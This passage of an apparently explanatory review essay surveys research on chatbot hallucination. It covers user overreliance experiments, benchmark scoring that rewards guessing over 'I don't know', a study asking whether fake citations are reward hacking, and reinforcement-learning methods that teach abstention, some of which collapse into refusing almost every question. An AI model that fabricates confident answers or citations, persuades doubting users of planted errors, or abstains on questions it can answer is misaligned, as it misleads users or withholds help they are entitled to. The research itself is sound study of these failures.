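Wording would matter less if users knew enough to spot the error. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that their chatbot, which ran on Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

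In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the chatbot declined 6% of the time. In a replication with 310 people that used prewritten wrong answers, the rate of declining fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In a third experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, some participants must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

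Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. If $p$ is now the chance of being right, answering earns $0.10(2p-1)$ dollars on average, so it pays only when $p$ is above one half. With AI, these participants had an average confidence of 73.5. If we read that as a percentage chance of being right, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents a question. They were right only 17% of the time, so they lost an average of over 6 cents. Their mistake was believing the chatbot, since answering was sensible given what they believed.

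The experiment shows how people treat wrong answers but doesn't measure how often they receive them. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered many of the same questions correctly.

A mixture of good and bad suggestions causes a different problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or their usual source at home. Each participant read medical scenarios, named possible conditions, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

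| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Compared with people using their usual sources | Worse | No significant difference |

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but many users left it out of their answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Overreliance alone doesn't explain this, because users also rejected good advice. The result supports the idea that people without medical knowledge can't easily tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one, and some judged suggestions by the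 model's manner instead. One participant explained a choice by noting that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Vague questions

Users also affect the answer by leaving out details. If the tenant asks "How long do I have to reply?" without naming a state, the chatbot has to ask which one or assume one.

Sadi and colleagues measured the effect by writing each of their 142 questions in a specific and a vague form. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the vague questions. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% for the specific form to 52.0% for the vague form. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super to 18 for Gemma 3 27B.

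Vague questions didn't end in wrong answers more often than clear ones (34.5% compared with 38.5%), because the models asked for clarification so often. The danger arises when a model answers a vague question anyway, since the wording of the answer doesn't show that the model guessed. Wrong answers to vague questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for clear questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

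People also leave out important details when they ask about their health. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations in their study, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

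Participants in the medical study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the 94.9% and 34.5% figures are out of date. The gap between them may not have closed, because a model with better medical knowledge still can't account for a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned. Newer models also make mistakes when no user is involved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of GPT-5.5 and two other models on respiratory questions, found that all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

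### Why people don't check

For the film questions, a participant who didn't remember the scene could do little but trust the chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead gave people problems they could check by thinking, taken from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test's puzzles suggest a quick wrong answer that most people can correct with some effort. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot's advice was right.

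Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on fluid intelligence or the inclination to think hard, were more likely to accept its answers. The chatbot's errors in this experiment were bad reasoning rather than invented facts. But people who won't take a minute to work through a puzzle seem even less likely to look for a court case, which can take an afternoon.

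Outside the laboratory, Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. That figure could be too low, because it misses anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere. It could also be too high, because the researchers excluded answers that got no reply, which would leave out a tenant who copied *Brandt* and closed the chat.

Many of these checks are also weak, because a user who asks "Are you sure?", as Allan Brooks did, is asking the same system that made the claim.

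*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees reported relying on AI output without verifying it.

### What overreliance looks like

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 participants while they used a chatbot with planted errors. They ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot, built on GPT-4, gave a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and defended them if a participant objected. The researchers measured how much of this misinformation affected each participant's final work.

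Five patterns distinguished people who relied on the errors heavily from those who did not:

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | 5–6 copy or paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully before asking anything |
| Consulting (survival) | Returned to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone |
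| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Doubting (survival) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

The last pattern is the most worrying, though only nine people showed it. They apparently suspected an error and raised it with the chatbot, whose replies persuaded them to drop their doubts. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with GPT "and it convinced me". In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, these people had scepticism without successful verification.

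The patterns are correlations. The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, so some of the copying may reflect the time limit. Only 18 of the 154 groups of similar behaviour that the software found passed the reliability checks and showed clearly high or low overreliance. Another set of participants might produce a somewhat different list.

### Warnings, uncertainty, links and training

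A general warning is the easiest remedy to provide, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment they review, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. This makes sense because the same warning appears next to good and bad answers, so it gives users no reason to suspect a particular answer.

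A remedy can also reduce overreliance by making people distrust everything. Bo and colleagues tested three measures on 400 people, who solved logic problems and made numerical estimates with AI advice. One group saw a permanent disclaimer, a second saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that left out the answer, which they had to work out themselves. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally didn't make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) is somewhat more positive about simple, permanent disclaimers, and notes that highlighting and withheld answers often slow users down.

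Showing users a model's uncertainty has worked better in experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which it helped people recognise unreliable advice and rely on it less. But it can help only if it appears mainly on wrong answers, and the hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured barely meet that condition. Developers could instead match an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that this brought users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy.

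Source links make answers easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for them relatively strong. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Yet few people in such studies open the links. In the tenant's case, the fabrication is itself a citation, and Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references, even fabricated ones, until they checked them.

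Users seem to notice the problem with sources when asked about it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, by Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), 193 people tried to provoke errors from chatbots and then rated them on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, they gave factual accuracy 0.34 and the verifiability of sources only 0.18. Nobody has yet compared these impressions with the chatbots' measured accuracy.

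Training that describes where a system tends to fail looks more promising than a general warning. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus with instant feedback also helped, raising the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42% in an experiment by Shaw and Nave with 450 people.

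| Measure | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Medical students making diagnoses | No significant change in following advice |
| Uncertain wording | Real conversations (Biswas and Lin) | Ratio of checking to accepting 10% higher |
| Web address in the answer | Real conversations (Biswas and Lin) | Ratio of checking to accepting 73% higher |
| Reminders of a 10-cent gain or loss | Film questions with AI (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Correct answers up from 11% to 16%; declined answers up from 2% to 8% |
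| 20-cent bonus and instant feedback | Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | Rejection of wrong advice up from 20% to 42% |

The two figures from real conversations don't establish that the wording or the link caused people to check. People may ask harder questions, or ask for sources, when they already intend to check. The largest effect in the table is also the hardest to reproduce in a product, because instant feedback requires a system that can already identify the answer as wrong, whereas the tenant learns of the error from the judge.

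Organisations may also undermine their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company that puts a disclaimer on its chatbot usually also advertises the chatbot as reliable. They found very little direct research on whether people check answers from an airline's or hospital's chatbot less than answers from other sources, so the brand's effect is still unknown.

### Whether users adapt

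Users may become more careful after a few bad answers, so these experiments may catch people at their most naive. A survey by Ryser and colleagues provides some support for this. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% had encountered them. Asked how this had affected their trust, 31% reported a large loss and 20% a small one. Some also adjusted their trust to the stakes. One respondent trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

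The other 49% reported no change in trust. Some of them may have been cautious already, so this doesn't mean that half of users fail to learn. But the survey recorded only what people said about their trust, not whether they checked any answers. A few lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example of a hallucination, which suggests they had not noticed any before. Users can learn only from the errors they notice, and they mistake the rest for good answers.

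Better models could also reverse the learning. If errors become rarer, users' estimate of $p$ falls and fewer checks seem worthwhile. The evidence for this is indirect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but none of the studies in their table varied a model's error rate and measured how often people checked its answers.

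Even if checking does decline, users may still be better off. Suppose a share $e$ of answers is wrong and the user catches a share $v$ of the errors. The share of answers that mislead the user is then

$$e(1-v)$$

Careful users have the most to lose from relaxing when a model improves. A lawyer who catches 80% of the errors from a model that is wrong 10% of the time is misled by 2% of its answers. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and the lawyer relaxes and catches only 20% of its errors, that share doubles to 4%. A user who caught only 20% of the old model's errors was misled by 8% of answers, and would be misled by at most 5% with the new model, even without checking. The lawyer is certain to be misled less often only if the model's error rate falls below 2%, and even then may start to use it for more important work, where an error can do more harm.

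Several of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, including the three in the medical study, the GPT-4 system that Liu and colleagues used, and the ChatGPT of late 2024 that people described to Ryser and colleagues. The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied end in October 2025. Current systems probably make fewer errors and may show more links. The experiments with planted errors should stay relevant longer because they measure how people respond to a wrong answer, though people with two more years of experience might respond differently.

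## How training and scoring lead models to guess

Users would have fewer fabrications to catch if models declined to answer more often when they lacked the facts. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that pretraining leads a model to write some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They argued that later training could remove many of these, but developers compare models by scores that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

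### Errors from error-free text

The first part relies on a proof that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The recognition task is to label each text in a set as valid or not. Half the texts are valid and drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues treat a text as labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. By their Theorem 1, a model that labels badly must also write badly, unless one of the last two terms is large:

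$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{err}$ | The probability that a text the model writes is an error |
| $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | The share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| $\lvert\mathcal{V}\rvert/\lvert\mathcal{E}\rvert$ | The number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors |
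| $\delta$ | The calibration term: the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up |

The factor of 2 appears because valid texts make up only half of the pile. The ratio is usually tiny. For a question about a birthday, it is about 0.5%, because there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The calibration term is also small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities slightly would reduce the pretraining loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

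A model that never errs is still possible under the theorem. In the MIT lecture, Kalai and colleagues applied it to a model that answers everything with "I don't know". That model makes no errors, but it is useless at predicting text. Its $\delta$ is close to 1 because very little real text consists of that sentence.

Labelling is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess at these,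 so it should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

The exact bound, Theorem 3, holds with 99% probability for $N$ training examples:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if every question asks for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays is about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

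The unavoidable errors are about facts the model never saw, not facts it saw once. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that remembers every birthday after a single mention but still errs at almost the singleton rate. Its training data can include abstentions, but the learner abstains on each question only as often as the text does. That doesn't help with an unseen birthday, because the person who wrote the obituary knew the date and had no reason to abstain.

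The proof assumes that the facts are independent, that each can be worded only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be more common in real conditions, and they cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training data.

The birthday argument fits the tenant's invented precedent less well. Published works tend to appear many times in training text, in reference lists and on web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They class this as a separate cause of error, a poor model. An old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is an extreme case. After "She lost it and was completely out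 of", it has no basis for predicting "her mind" over "his mind", because "She" is too far back. Given equal numbers of sentences about men and women, it will be wrong at least half the time.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Theorem 1 applies less strongly after pretraining, because later training can make a model poorly calibrated in this sense but more truthful. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. They therefore attribute the errors that remain to how models are scored.

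Plain accuracy scoring gives an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering is worthwhile only if its average score is above zero:

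$$p-(1-p)L>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Average score when 60% sure | When 80% sure | When 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and abstain when it is 9. The net score described earlier has a penalty of 1, so it still rewards a model for citing a court case that has a 55% chance of being real.

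Few influential benchmarks penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help, so "I don't know" could score lower than a fabricated answer.

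Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. The *Nature* paper compares them on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
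| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher in the first comparison, although more than three-quarters of its responses are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2. Kalai and colleagues give somewhat different percentages on OpenAI's website, taken from an earlier company report, but the pattern is the same.

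GPT-5-mini also seems to abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct.

The comparison also counts slightly against the theory, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. Developers evidently don't always choose the model with the highest accuracy score. The paper shows what the benchmarks reward, but gives no direct evidence of how much those rewards influence companies' decisions.

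### Telling the model the rules

Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers and told test-takers the penalty, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on four frontier models of late 2025. The experiment asked whether a score would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The arrows show the change from no safeguard to the safeguard:

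| Model | Accuracy, rules unstated | Net score, rules unstated | Accuracy, rules stated | Net score, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

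Without stated rules, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but prevented many errors. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, judging by the gap between its accuracy and net score. Once the rules were stated, the safeguard raised every score.

Part of that result comes from the study's design. When the stated penalty was zero, the models had no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers. The gains in the fourth column come from choosing between answers rather than from abstaining. The third column shows that the safeguard can also raise scores under an unstated penalty. Stating the penalty mainly lets a benchmark keep accuracy as one of its scores without discouraging caution on the others.

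Instructions alone didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Search and reinforcement learning

Search gives a model more facts, but it doesn't change how the model is scored. If the tenant's chatbot searches for a precedent and finds none, scoring by accuracy still favors naming one over saying it found none.

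Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, observed this in a small search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it by reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. It then abstained on 1.2% of test questions and was wrong on about 44%. A version that had only imitated a stronger model's searches, with no abstentions among its examples, never abstained, so the reward may not have created the habit, though it did little to change it.

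A more direct test of the incentive theory gave a mixed result. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later versions than in the base models.

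A base model often continues a question without giving a sourced answer, so it probably has fewer chances to invent a citation. These figures therefore may not count against a theory that traces errors to pretraining. The rise after later training would be expected if raters reward answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting the data, that the rise would be largest where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the rest, since a model trained to do as it's told will supply citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could establish the cause.

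Models seem to contain information they could use to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They compared each model's scores, just before it wrote its first token, for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

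Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers tended to favour answering, and those in later layers counteracted this too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. So at least some guessing happens because models fail to act on information they have, as the incentive theory predicts. The study can't show whether scoring caused that failure.

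### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Better incentives would have limited value if every model had to hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that any computable language model must do so. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues present several proofs of this kind in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

One proof that every model must sometimes be wrong starts by listing all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the true answer to the first question as something the first model doesn't output, and does the same for the second question and second model, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this for every program, so a model that must always answer yes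 or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

Kalai and colleagues reply in the preprint that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". The reply works because the proofs do not allow for abstention. In the halting proof, the model can output only 0 or 1. In the first proof, anything other than the true answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods.

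*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses a classical result to show that no program can say yes to every statement provable in a standard formal theory of arithmetic and no to every statement refutable in it, even if the program may abstain on the rest. A system that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have provable answers. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly.

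This has little bearing on the tenant. The published reports are a finite collection that can be searched for *Brandt v. Kessel Properties*, so no theorem implies that a chatbot must be wrong about whether the case is there.

### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can penalise guesses in training as well as in benchmarks. The simplest method is to use the net score as the reward. *TIAR* (2026) reports that TruthRL, a 2025 system that used three-level rewards of this kind, reduced hallucination by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

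But a fixed reward for abstaining can also teach a model to abstain on nearly every question. Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent 0.05 points for an abstention. By the arithmetic above, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Yet when they trained it from scratch, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. An agent that can't yet search well is rarely right, so it probably learns to abstain for the small, certain reward before it learns to answer.

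*KARL* (2026) describes how training can lead a model to always abstain. A common training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are always the ones reinforced. Once every response is an abstention, they all score the same and learning stops.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general analysis. If a model answers with probability $a$, the training signal for changing $a$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$. This equals 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, weakens by the same factor. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to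 start again.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions from the easier part of the mixture, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. The probability of answering also collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

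The collapse doesn't always happen. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided it partly because its training questions were probably easy enough that answering was rewarded on average. They designed their own training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and limited the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so ordinary training may be less prone to collapse.

There are at least two ways round the problem. Zhang and colleagues made the reward depend on the question. Before the main training, they measured how often an earlier version of the agent solved each question. In their best setting, abstaining started out worth about 0.13 points on a question it had solved half the time and 0.45 on one it had never solved. The reward also fell whenever the agent began to abstain too often. For agents that had first learned to search by imitation, the results were:

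| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | About 44% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | About 27% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted to the question | 52.9% | About 28% | 19.2% |

The adjusted reward prevented about as many errors as the fixed one and lost fewer right answers. Zhang and colleagues picked the best of several settings after seeing the results, so a developer might get slightly worse results in practice.

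Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns points for being right and for reporting a confidence close to its real chance of being right. After training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold below which the product says "I don't know". With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the test questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. A developer could set a high threshold for legal questions and a low one for pub quizzes without training the model again. *I-CALM* (2026) avoids additional training altogether by encouraging the model to abstain at the time of answering.

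These experiments used small models and mostly short factual questions. They show that training can reduce guessing, but it's less clear how well the methods work for a long legal answer in which one citation out of twelve is invented.

### Whether users would accept it

A user who can see both kinds of error should usually prefer the more cautious model. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini gives 4.6 fewer right answers than o4-mini but 56 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. In a court filing, a wrong answer does far more harm than that.

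Users notice an abstention at once but may never discover a fabrication. To them, GPT-5-mini would seem to fail to answer 63 questions out of 100, while o4-mini would seem to answer nearly all of them. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance. If customers choose products the same way, developers will still have a commercial reason to build models that guess, even if benchmarks improve.

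The evidence is limited, and SimpleQA probably overstates how much users lose when a model abstains. It includes questions such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, and most people ask about more familiar things. An abstention can also be more useful than a bare "I don't know". The tenant's chatbot could have said that it couldn't identify a decision on those exact facts, described the ruling in *Javins*, and suggested asking a law librarian for a local case.

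## Whether fabrication is a failure of development or of use

An invented court case hurts the tenant only if the chatbot makes it up and the tenant files it without looking it up. Whether the failure lies mainly with the chatbot's developers or its user affects who should fix the problem and, in a lawsuit, who pays. Li and colleagues class hallucination as a failure of development and evaluation, although most of the incidents they studied involved a failure of use.

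### Four stages of failure

Li and colleagues sorted 14 failure modes by the stage at which each arises:

| Stage | Incidents | What goes wrong | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems that safety features or a better-built model can't fix | Data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | The system's technical behaviour | Hallucination (56), failure to meet contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failed commonsense reasoning (2) |
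| Release | 9 | What the maker fails to tell users or to foresee | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency (3) |
| Use | 301 | The user's error or intention | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

The four totals add up to 540, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can involve several stages.

People who believe a false answer account for little of the large total for use. Excluding malicious use leaves only about 100 use-related incidents, and most of those involve undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating with a chatbot. The tenant's mistake falls under improper use, which means using a system for work that needs professional training or must meet industry standards, and failing to review the output properly.

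The coders found improper use in only 23 incidents, so at least 33 of the 56 hallucination incidents did not involve it. This seems to support blaming development, but some of the gap arises because the definition of improper use covers only professional work. If a traveller believes an invented timetable, for example, the codebook has no entry for the failure to check it.

### Where the category came from

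In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argued that debates about AI ethics often skip the question of whether a system works at all. They reviewed 283 reported incidents and drew up a taxonomy of the ways AI systems fail. One type, implementation failures, covers faults in how developers carried out a design. Li and colleagues later divided this type into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms. Because the older taxonomy dealt with engineering, they had to write most of the use-related entries themselves.

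Hallucination therefore counts as a technical failure partly because the classification was inherited. The coders did not compare how much developers and users had contributed to each incident, and could hardly have done so from news reports. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine a system's components using public data. The coders would probably not have known, for example, if a deployer had instructed its chatbot never to admit ignorance.

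They also linked the stages to a framework by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. These researchers, all at Google DeepMind, propose testing AI systems at three layers, each of which takes in more of the system's surroundings:

| Layer | What evaluators study | A question about the tenant's chatbot | Who is best placed to test it |
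|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system and its parts in isolation | How often does it invent a precedent? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a purpose | How many tenants notice, and how many file the case anyway? | Whoever builds the application |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Do courts now spend longer checking filings? | Governments and other outside bodies |

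Li and colleagues place development failures, including hallucination, largely at the capability layer. But Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main example of why capability tests aren't enough. These tests can show that a system is likely to produce false statements, but whether anyone believes them also depends on who is asking, for what purpose, and how the product presents the answer.

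This reasoning comes from safety engineering, where an older approach checked each component separately and added up the results. Weidinger and colleagues think that approach fails when people and software interact freely, because harm can arise from the interaction. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, for example, the models did much better alone than people did with the models' help. The framework therefore supports testing models for fabrication, but not treating the resulting harm as the developer's failure alone.

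### An argument for blaming development

Li and colleagues don't argue for their classification at length. A reasonable argument for it has three premises:

1. The false content exists before the user acts on it.
2. Developers' choices in training, testing and model selection change how often it appears.
3. A failure belongs to the stage where someone can best prevent it.

It is usually clear that the fabrication came before the user's decision to rely on it. The model had already produced the fabricated case *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* when the tenant decided to file it. Users do influence the output, since vague questions lead to more errors. But vague questions are common, and a developer can plan for them.

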